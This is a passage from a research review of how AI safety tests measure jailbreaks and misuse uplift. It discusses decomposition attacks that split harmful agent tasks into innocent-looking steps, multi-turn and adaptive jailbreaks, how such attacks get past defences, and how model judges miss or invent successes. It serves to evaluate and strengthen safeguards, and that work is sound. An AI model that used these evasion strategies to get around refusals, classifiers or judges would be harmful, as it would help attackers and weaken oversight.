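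However, the three models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models.

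Errors in the answer key could make the measured uplift too low or too high. If the key is wrong and GPT-5's help leads the attacker to the true answer, the test counts a success as a failure. If GPT-5 makes the same mistake as the key, the test counts a wrong answer as harmful help. Experts could check the key by answering the fifty questions independently, which would take much less work than checking thousands.

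### Selecting questions that the weak model got wrong

The difficulty filter uses the weak model's wrong answers to choose the questions, and the weak model's score on those questions is then the baseline for uplift. This can inflate uplift in two ways.

The first is luck. Suppose the weak model guesses on every question. The filter keeps the questions on which it happened to guess badly, so it would average 12.5% on them during filtering but return to 25% on a fresh run. A tester who took the baseline from the filtering runs would overstate uplift by 12.5 points. Running the weak model again after filtering corrects this, and its scores of 27.6% to 33.2% without the strong model are above the 20% that the filter allowed.

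The second is that the filter favours questions that are unusually hard for the particular models doing the filtering. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measured this effect by letting groups of models vote on which questions to keep. With eight models voting on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a voter scored 6.48 points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. With four voters, the penalty was about 9.8 points. On a coding benchmark, about a third of the penalty remained when the voters were scored on answers that had played no part in the vote and used a different prompt format. Brown and colleagues filtered with only two weak models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was also the baseline and the attacker. A fresh run may therefore not remove all of the bias.

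Keeping only the questions that the weak model gets wrong also raises the share with errors in the answer key. Suppose, for illustration, that the key was wrong for 2% of the 1,227 questions, or about 25, and that the weak model knew the true answers. The filter would keep all 25, and they would make up half of the final set. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar pattern in language tests, where filtering favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed.

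The refusal filter has the same problem. It selected questions that Claude Sonnet refused, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low direct score of 3.0% is partly a result of the selection. GPT-5 was not used in the filter, which makes its 1.3% more informative. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety test, kept only questions that at least two of five model families refused. It checked for this bias by comparing 15 models from those families with three from outside them.

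The simplest safeguard is to measure uplift with models that took no part in the filtering. Brown and colleagues tried a less refined version of the attack with several larger open models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions on its own and 78% with GPT-5's help, an uplift of 10 points. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both ways, so it showed no uplift, although its score alone may be inflated because a Qwen3 model helped set the answer key. Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points, but its starting score of 34% was low partly because it refused some of the questions.

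BSD therefore meets the second criterion only for an attacker with a small model. Someone able to run Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen3-235B would have gained little from GPT-5 on these questions. As open models improve, any fixed set of tasks becomes less useful for showing uplift, so testers have to replace the tasks with harder ones.

### Longer tasks for agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which replaces exam questions with 253 tasks for agents (models that can use software tools). An agent works in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. The harmful tasks include altering audit records and stealing data.

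The first of its four criteria is that the whole task must be harmful, and the last is that it must be too difficult for a weak model without safeguards. Both closely match criteria used by Brown and colleagues. The other two are that the task must need a series of dependent steps and that each step must look harmless on its own. The researchers wrote 101 task templates by hand, each a diagram of steps and the information that passes between them. They filled these in with specific tools, had GPT-4o write the task descriptions, and checked the results manually.

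GPT-4o also split each task into an average of six instructions. Three safety classifiers, reading each instruction on its own, labelled about 97% of them harmless. The researchers then gave the instructions to the agent one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, so only the changes in the simulated company carried over.

| Agent | Refused whole task | Refused any part of split task | Completed whole task | Completed split task |
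|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

This design avoids the main problems of multiple-choice tests. An agent is unlikely to complete a task by guessing, and most of the checks look for a concrete change, such as a new row in a database. The remaining checks are done by language models, which can introduce scoring errors.

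Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, but better safeguards were not the main reason. Refusals accounted for only 26% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 32% of GPT-5.6's. In the other failures, the agent tried to do the task and made a mistake, often by overthinking, according to the researchers. A more reliable agent with the same safeguards might complete many more tasks. DecompBench also has no counterpart to Brown and colleagues' third criterion, so some tasks may be too hard for any current agent. The refusal rate on split tasks therefore measures the safeguards better than the completion rate does.

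The weak model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusal training, completed none of the whole tasks. The formula for misuse uplift gives 42.7 points for Claude Opus 5. But the researchers did not report how the weak model did on the split tasks, which may be easier. Of the tasks it did not refuse, Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% when whole and 33% when split.

GLM-5.3 is an even more important comparison because anyone can download it. It completed more of the split tasks than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so an attacker with the hardware to run it might gain nothing from the two closed models on these tasks. DecompBench shows that the closed models' safeguards miss split tasks, but it does not show that fixing those safeguards would stop such an attacker.

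### Restricted release

Publishing a set of hard, harmful tasks could help attackers. Developers could also train their models to refuse those particular tasks, and the test would then no longer measure much. Brown and colleagues therefore share BSD only with researchers who apply. Applicants must describe their purpose, affiliation and data security, and agree not to share the questions. Access to DecompBench is less clear. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes the dataset as publicly available in its conference abstract, but states in its appendix that access will be given only under usage terms.

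Restricting access prevents most outsiders from checking the answer key, looking for questions that are easy to guess or testing a new model on the same tasks. They could rerun the pipeline, but it would produce different questions, and it relies on commercial models that their developers can withdraw. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes how the loss of a model affected TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its creators had filtered questions with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so the researchers could not build an equivalent new set for that part of the test.

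Benchmark creators can publish some of the evidence even if they keep the questions private. Li recommends that they name the models they filtered with, state the exact filtering rule and keep each model's result on each question. Ding published the distribution of answers to each GPQA question without the question text, which is enough to repeat the main analysis. If Brown and colleagues did the same for BSD, outsiders could measure the effects of selection, although checking the answer key would still require experts with access to the questions.

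## Simulating the attacker

Once the tester has chosen the tasks, the attacks can come from a fixed set of conversations written in advance, an automated attacker that writes its messages during the test, an attacker adapted to the particular defence, or skilled people. A low success rate means something different for each source.

### Fixed sets of conversations

A fixed set of conversations takes little compute to run and gives every model the same messages, so it suits comparisons between models or between versions of one model. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Song, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to write the conversations, tested them on several other open models and kept those that usually worked. With one attempt each, the conversations succeeded 74.8% of the time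 against GPT-4.1-mini, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, compared with 40.2% for the best earlier set.

The researchers discarded conversations that failed, so 74.8% is not the chance that a typical attack succeeds. A low rate on such a set is hard to interpret too, because it may only mean that the conversations are out of date. Song and colleagues made another 880 conversations with the newer model GPT-OSS-20B as the practice target. These succeeded 32.4% of the time against GPT-5, while none of the four older sets exceeded 9%. A tester with only the older sets would have thought GPT-5 much safer. But the size of the gap depends on the judge. With a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, the success rates for all five sets were between 42% and 55%.

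A fixed script also can't respond to what the model writes. If the model refuses at the third turn, the script sends the fourth message as though the model had complied. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that the model resists these conversations as written, possibly because the developer trained it on them.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of fixed attacks matters. It tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous domain, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) met this standard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The experts mostly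 exploited the same weak points as the random search, so random attacks gave a fair idea of where the safeguards were weak, but they badly understated how easily a knowledgeable person could exploit them.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues note that this does not guarantee security. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If one in 10,000 combinations worked, there would be over 10,000 working attacks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The researchers also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

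### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is usually another language model, which reads each reply and decides what to send next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes a campaign that used such an attacker, with no human expert involved. It covers 7,826 harmful goals and counts a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. Fable 5 produced 620 confirmed harmful replies and Opus 4.8 produced 1,315. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining weakness.

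This is consistent with Timm and colleagues finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a dangerous domain, while the automated campaign counted individual replies across ten categories of harm. But read separately, the two results give very different impressions of the model.

A low success rate from an automated attacker shows that this attacker usually failed with this budget. To find out how much such details matter, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks from interchangeable components, so that researchers could change one component while keeping the others fixed. The components set the overall strategy, write messages, revise messages that fail, decide whether to continue, retry or restart, and judge the results.

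The researchers first ran each attack with its original settings on 159 harmful tasks, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges with no restarts, and finally required three judges to agree on each success. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

| Type of attack | Original settings and judge | 10 exchanges, original judge | 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
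|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance (A) | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Fixed strategy, messages planned in advance (B) | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Varied strategies, messages written in response to replies | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Varied strategies, messages planned in advance | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Fixed strategy, messages written in response to replies (Crescendo) | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

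Crescendo had the lowest rate under the original settings but the second highest under the common ones, while attack B fell from second highest to lowest. A developer could have made GPT-5 look either very weak or fairly strong just by choosing among these published attacks and their settings.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with those of the other attacks. The component that writes the messages made the most difference, and the revision and retry rules mattered less. Repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as a pool of different strategies, so deliberately varying the strategy was not essential.

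An attack that combined the best components of two existing attacks beat both of them on 19 of 21 models, in several cases beating Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points. A tester who runs several published attacks and finds few weaknesses may therefore still underestimate what someone could do by recombining their parts.

### Attackers adapted to the defence

The attacks above were not designed with any particular defence in mind, but a real attacker can study a defence and look for a way around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this for 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

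The 12 defences included protective instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The failure rate of one training-based defence rose from 2% to 96%, and even the most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

An automated search with no knowledge of the defence beat one hidden check 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised this to 95%. Much of the defence's failure therefore came from a more thorough search, which any attacker with enough computing power could attempt.

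Most of the 12 defences guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with large computing resources, so their results do not show that these defences can be broken with little computing power. The results do show, more generally, that a defence can do very well against old attacks and fail almost completely against new ones.

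That lesson applies to MultiBreak's results for defended models. In a separate run, Song and colleagues added a defence designed for multi-turn attacks to GPT-4.1-mini, and the attack success rate fell from 71.0% to 19.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 62.1% to 18.1% with one defence and to 24.0% with another. These are large drops, but the researchers had selected conversations that worked on models without these defences. An attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often, and the test can't show how much more often.

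A low attack success rate from an attacker who adapts to the defense is stronger evidence than the same rate from a fixed set of attacks, although the attacker may still not have thought of an attack that would work.

### Skilled people

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, had people attack models over several turns. Defences that had reportedly failed against fewer than 10% of automated single-message attacks failed against the human attackers more than 70% of the time on HarmBench. The researchers published 537 of the successful jailbreaks, which average about five messages. The attackers also recovered biosecurity knowledge from models that developers had trained to forget it.

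The study tested models that are now old, and it did not establish why the defences failed in conversation. Unlike the automated attacks, the attackers were human and used several turns, so either difference could explain their higher success rate.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated attacker more directly, through an online competition with over 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. One success by any participant was enough to count, so the result shows that hundreds of people can find attacks that one program misses, but not that a typical person is better than the program.

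Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded in more cases than human testers had. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of the same kind, which few attackers could afford. A developer with access to such a system can no longer assume that its strongest testers are people, although the comparison did not cover multi-turn jailbreaks.

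How often human attackers succeed depends on who they are, how long they try and what they stand to gain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a fairly demanding test. Participants receive eight harmful questions and access to the defended model, and look for one approach that works on all eight. A reply counts if it earns at least half the score of a reply from a model without safeguards. This is a clear standard for a general-purpose jailbreak, but an attacker who needs the answer to only one question doesn't have to meet it.

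Participants also report their own development time, so the figures are weak evidence for a claim about effort. When totaling attack queries, the researchers include only participants whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who were using the access for something else, but it would also exclude a covert attacker whose messages rarely trigger a classifier.

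Five hundred volunteers are not a random sample of the people who might attack a product, so turning their results into a statistical guarantee would require a justified way to sample attackers.

### Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks

If multi-turn attacks find more weaknesses, we would expect them to succeed more often than single-turn prompts against the same model. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested this on 15 commercial models, with 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection.

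Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9%, and multi-turn rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. The table shows seven of the 15 configurations.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 points |
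| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 points |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 points |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 points |

The comparison is good evidence that a single-turn score predicts multi-turn performance poorly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe in the first column, but not in the second.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the turns themselves. An attacker who may use several turns can always stop after one, so the option of more turns cannot make the attacker worse off. Nova Lite's multi-turn rate can therefore be lower than its single-turn rate only if the multi-turn attacks in the test were in some way weaker than the single-turn prompts. The two sets of attacks may also have differed in strength for Gemini 3 Pro, so some of its 55-point increase may not be due to the extra turns.

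The two sides of the comparison also used different numbers of model calls. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and other safeguards of a finished product. Only tests of live products can cover those safeguards.

### Do turns help, or just attempts?

Researchers disagree about why multi-turn attacks succeed so often. One explanation is that conversation itself weakens a model's safeguards, because earlier turns make a later request seem acceptable. The other is that an attacker who sends more messages has more chances to succeed. Developers need to train models on long dialogues if the first explanation is right, but would gain more from limiting retries if the second is.

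Giving single-turn and multi-turn attacks the same number of model calls separates the benefit of multiple turns from the benefit of extra calls. Suppose a single-turn attack sends one message for each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 10, while a five-turn attack succeeds on 35. The five-turn attack looks more than three times as effective, but it also used five calls per task instead of one.

The tester gives the single-turn attack five attempts at each of the 100 tasks. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance, the attack will succeed on about 41 tasks, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. That is more than the 35 tasks on which the multi-turn attack succeeded, so the extra turns gained nothing. If instead the model always helps with the same 10 tasks and always refuses the other 90, five attempts will still succeed on only 10, and the multi-turn attack's other 25 successes are due to the conversation.

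The tester has to run the extra attempts, because estimates of their effect based on the first attempt can be far off. MultiBreak's conversations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 74.8% of the time with one attempt and 88.4% with ten. If attempts were independent and all the conversations equally effective, ten attempts would have succeeded almost every time.

Equal calls still leave one thing unexplained. In a conversation, the attacker learns from each reply, and the model is also reading everything that came before. A third arm can separate these effects:

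| Arm | Calls per task | Attacker sees earlier replies | Model sees earlier turns | Successes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated attempts, each in a new session | 5 | No | No | 20 of 100 |
| Five attempts, each revised after the last reply, each in a new session | 5 | Yes | No | 31 of 100 |
| One conversation of five turns | 5 | Yes | Yes | 35 of 100 |

With these figures, learning from replies accounts for 11 successes and the conversation itself for only four.

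Repeating a plain request can often succeed without any jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, the 2026 study used a setting that makes replies unusually random, and many of the requests were not really harmful. Even so, a jailbreak method that needs 50 attempts should count as effective only if it does better than sending the plain request 50 times.

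Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that saw the result of each query did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased. The task was to make a model break its developer's instructions, so the size of the effect may differ for attempts to extract harmful knowledge.

The evidence that the model must see the earlier turns is weaker. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) replayed successful multi-turn attacks in new conversations without their earliest messages. On average, about the last half of the messages was enough to get as far as the original attack. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone. The attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to discover what to ask later, a benefit that the second arm in the table measures. In *David vs. Goliath*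 (2026), automated attackers trained to use one turn or up to three turns also peaked at similar success rates, 73.1% and 77.4% respectively.

By contrast, the *SoK* survey finds that deliberate organisation matters more than extra queries, and Song and colleagues also argue that turns help. In a test of 50 new harmful goals against Llama 3.1 8B, plain single messages succeeded 8.0% of the time and conversations of two to six turns 20.8% of the time. But if each attempt had an independent 8.0% chance, at least one of four would succeed 28% of the time, so this difference alone does not show that the conversation helped. The rate also fell to 14.8% for conversations of seven to ten turns.

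These results suggest that extra attempts and feedback explain much of the advantage multi-turn attacks have in getting past a model's refusals. However, the experiments used different models and tasks, and none ran all three arms.

Monitors and account bans could change the answer. Someone who sends the same blunt request 50 times is easy to notice, while a covert conversation of 50 ordinary-looking messages may not be. Extra turns could therefore help an attacker avoid detection even if they do nothing to weaken refusals. To find out, a developer should run the matched comparison with and without these safeguards.

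### What a report has to state

Two success rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar opportunities. A report should state at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Maximum turns | A limit of three turns may end an attack before it reaches the harmful request |
| Attempts per task | Ten attempts instead of one raised MultiBreak's success against Llama 3.1 8B from 68.2% to 93.8% |
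| Resets | An attacker who can go back to an earlier turn or start again gets chances that a limit on turns does not count |
| Feedback visible to the attacker | Nasr and colleagues let attackers see some filters' confidence scores, which a product would normally hide |
| Stopping rule | An attacker who stops at the first success uses fewer calls than one who always spends the full budget, and a tester who gives up early on difficult tasks will miss successes |
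| Model version and settings | Turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast |

Ulurmak and Kurban would add the judge and the attacker's level of access. They also recommend setting the number of attempts before the test begins, so that a tester can't choose the most flattering number afterwards.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often don't make clear how they calculated their success rates, and that others usually can't correct this later without very detailed records. Testers should therefore record the result of every attempt, including the failures. Another researcher could then recalculate the rate for one, five or ten attempts and compare it with the rate from a test that allowed a different number.

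For attacks spread over several sessions, the report also has to give the number of sessions and accounts.

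## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The success rates in the previous section all depend on the judge. The judge can compare one reply with one request when the request is blunt, but after a covert attack it has to assess what the attacker can do with all the replies together.

### What counts as help

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies to jailbreaks into five groups: refusals, replies unrelated to the attacker's goal, incoherent replies, relevant replies that are wrong or unworkable, and real successes. A judge that checks only for refusals would count the last four groups as successes.

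Refusals are not always clear-cut either. Timm and colleagues told the people who labelled replies for their leaderboard to count a reply as a jailbreak if it gave specific, usable instructions, even if it started with an apology. A reply that agreed to help but stayed general did not count.

A fluent reply can also be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless subjects such as maths, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. This may matter less now, because Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which the loss disappeared as models became more capable. Their own leaderboard measures whether models give specific help, not whether the help is correct. Even correct help may add nothing if the attacker could get it elsewhere, so misuse uplift subtracts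 what a weak model achieves alone.

In a covert attack, the judge may not recognise what the attacker wants. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 2,817 transcripts from multi-turn jailbreak datasets and asked them to state the attacker's goal in one sentence. The models were right 47% to 61% of the time. On average, they identified 80.9% of the goals in jailbreaks written by people, but 24.3% in a set of automated ones. Among answers given with a stated confidence of at least 90%, 15% to 48% were wrong. The true scores may be lower, because a model marked the answers, and in a check against expert labels, about 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

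Testers can avoid this problem because they chose the task and know the goal. They should tell the judge the goal, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and also give it every reply and the attacker's combined answer. A monitor on a live product must work without this information.

### Four units of success

Testers also have to choose what counts as success. In the robot contest analogy used earlier, suppose the student asks the model about batteries, motors and light sensors in three separate sessions. The model answers fluently, but the battery it recommends is too weak to start both motors. The student combines the answers into a plan that covers every item on the tester's checklist, such as power, steering and sensing. A weak model that anyone can download also produces a plan that covers every item when given the same questions.

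| Unit of success | The judge's question | Verdict on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful reply | Does any single reply contain a robot design? | Failed: each reply is ordinary electronics advice |
| Completed task | Does the combined plan cover the checklist? | Succeeded |
| Measured uplift | Does the student achieve more than with the weak model alone? | Failed: the weak model also covers the checklist |
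| Workable plan | Do experienced builders expect the robot to finish the course? | Failed: they notice the weak battery |

One more message could change these verdicts. Suppose the student shows the model the plan, and the model refuses to help with a contest entry, but its reply mentions that the battery is too weak. The student buys a bigger battery, and the builders now approve the plan. A strict judge would also count that refusal as a harmful reply.

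Counting harmful replies takes little work and suits most multi-turn attacks, but a system could pass this test while failing to stop any decomposition attacks. For those attacks, testers can use a checklist to confirm that the combined result is complete, but experts have to judge whether it would work. Testers also have to repeat the task with only the weak model to find out whether the attack improved the result.

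### ADVERSA: scoring every turn

A judge can also score each turn separately, which shows whether a model's resistance weakens or strengthens during an attack. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) did this with an automated attacker that targeted Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful goals once against each model, which gave 15 conversations of up to ten turns. The same three models, acting as judges, scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). An attack counted as successful if at least two of them gave a 4 or 5.

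Four of the 15 attacks succeeded (26.7%), three on the first turn and one on the second. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled towards 1 or 2 by turns six to ten. The models seemed to become more cautious as the attacks went on.

This is only weak evidence that long attacks fail. With 15 conversations, a rough 95% interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 52%. The attacker had also been trained only on single-message examples. In earlier 30-turn trials, its messages gradually drifted from the goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target model for its insights, so its later messages here may have been poor attacks. Each conversation also ended as soon as an attack succeeded, so the later turns come only from conversations in which the earlier turns had failed.

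The judges were unanimous about all four successes. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal was flat (1) or softened by acknowledging the topic or offering alternatives (2), a distinction that does not affect the success rate. But nobody compared the scores with human labels, so the agreement does not show that the judges were right.

Each judge saw the attacker's goal and the current reply, but not the earlier turns. A score of 3 means general content that is not usable on its own. Ten replies that each scored 3 would therefore count as a failed attack, even if together they completed the task.

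### How often model judges are wrong

To measure a judge's errors, a tester needs people to label some of the same transcripts. In *TAF-MED* (2026), physicians and a model judge assessed 400 multi-turn conversations between eight models and users who said they intended to treat themselves. The physicians found unsafe replies in 282 conversations. The judge caught 260 of these (92.2%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 118 safe conversations (3.4%).

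The judge did worse on the safer models. For the three models with the fewest unsafe conversations, it caught 57 of 68 unsafe conversations (84%), compared with 203 of 214 (95%) for the other five. Safer models may fail in subtler ways, although the difference is based on only 11 missed conversations in each group. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also used clinicians as the reference, and four model judges caught 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

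Both studies concern health advice, which can be easier to judge than jailbreaks. Song and colleagues had people check two model judges on a sample of their multi-turn jailbreaks. Llama Guard wrongly flagged none of the harmless replies from GPT-4.1-mini, but 60% of those from DeepSeek-7B. The other judge, a GPT model, agreed with people on only 13% of DeepSeek-7B's replies. It never wrongly flagged a harmless one, so every disagreement was a successful jailbreak that it missed. At most 13% of those replies were therefore harmless, so Llama Guard's 60% is based on few cases.

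Timm and colleagues' judge also misses many successes. It combines three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details, and reports a success only if all three are high enough. On 600 human-labelled replies, it reported 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of true successes, including 33% of those in biology.

A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on about three-quarters of the requests in a domain, so these misses can keep one from being counted. If a technique worked on every biology request and the judge missed a third of the successes, it would score only 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but their counts of universal jailbreaks are probably still too low.

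Other judges label far too many attacks as successful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 replies that a model judge had labeled as successes and confirmed only 1,437 (22%). One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. Using more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

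By contrast, Li and colleagues found that a judge made of several cooperating models had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 against human labels (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct). Error rates vary so much across these studies that a tester has to measure the judge's error rate on transcripts from the test itself.

A judge can also detect a problem without reporting it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a commercial assistant that takes food orders over several turns. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set, the model judge flagged suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for faults that span several turns, and the automated check did not use its scores. A judge of covert attacks therefore needs to be asked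 explicitly about the combined answers, and its response has to count towards the final verdict.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula can correct the success rate. Let *θ* be the true success rate, *s* the share of true successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly reports as successes. The observed rate *p* is then

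*p* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), which gives *θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks, mislabels 2% of failed attacks as successes, and reports success in 3% of all attempts. The true success rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. In 10,000 attempts, about 114 attacks succeed, and the judge identifies 102 of them. It also mislabels 198 of the 9,886 failures as successes, so about two-thirds of the 300 reported successes are mistakes.

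As the defence improves, the judge's false positives make up a larger share of the attacks it counts as successful, because fewer attacks succeed and the judge has more failed ones to misclassify. The table uses the same judge throughout.

| True success rate | Observed rate | Share of reported successes that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 8% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
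| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

If a developer cut the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) contains a real example from clinical advice. Of 120 replies, most clinicians considered 6.7% unsafe, while the judge flagged 44%. The judge caught every unsafe reply, but only 15% of its flags were correct.

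*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes adjusting the pass mark instead of correcting the observed rate. With the judge in the example, a claimed limit of 1% becomes an observed limit of 2.88%. With either method, the result depends heavily on *f*. The corrected rate in the example would be 2.2% if *f* were 1% instead of 2%, and zero if *f* were 3%.

The tester has to estimate *f* from human-labelled examples, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

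[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of attempts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. With 10,000 attempts and 500 labelled examples of each kind, the corrected rate of 1.1% has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be zero. About 93% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in *f*. Running more attacks would hardly help, and a tester with a limited budget should have people label mostly failures.

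The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the test as on the labelled examples. An attacker who uses the judge's scores to choose the next message can break this assumption by finding replies that fool the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the human labels contain mistakes, the measured error rates show how often the judge disagrees with the labellers rather than how often it is wrong.

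When the measured success rate is near zero, even the judge's inconsistency matters. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one model judge gave different verdicts on 4.7% of pairs of identical inputs, which is more than the observed success rate in the example. High agreement between judges is also weak evidence that their verdicts are reliable. On a target that refused nearly everything, two judges agreed on 90% to 93% of replies, mostly because refusals are easy to recognise. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.43 to 0.52.

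If the judge finds no successful attacks, the correction can't recover the true rate. The defence may be perfect, or the judge may be unable to recognise this kind of attack, as happened with the automated check on the faulty food orders.

### Expert review of successes and failures

Experts can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking the verdicts. In the example with 10,000 attempts, they would review all 300 reported successes and confirm about 102. That removes the false reports but does not find the successes the judge missed.

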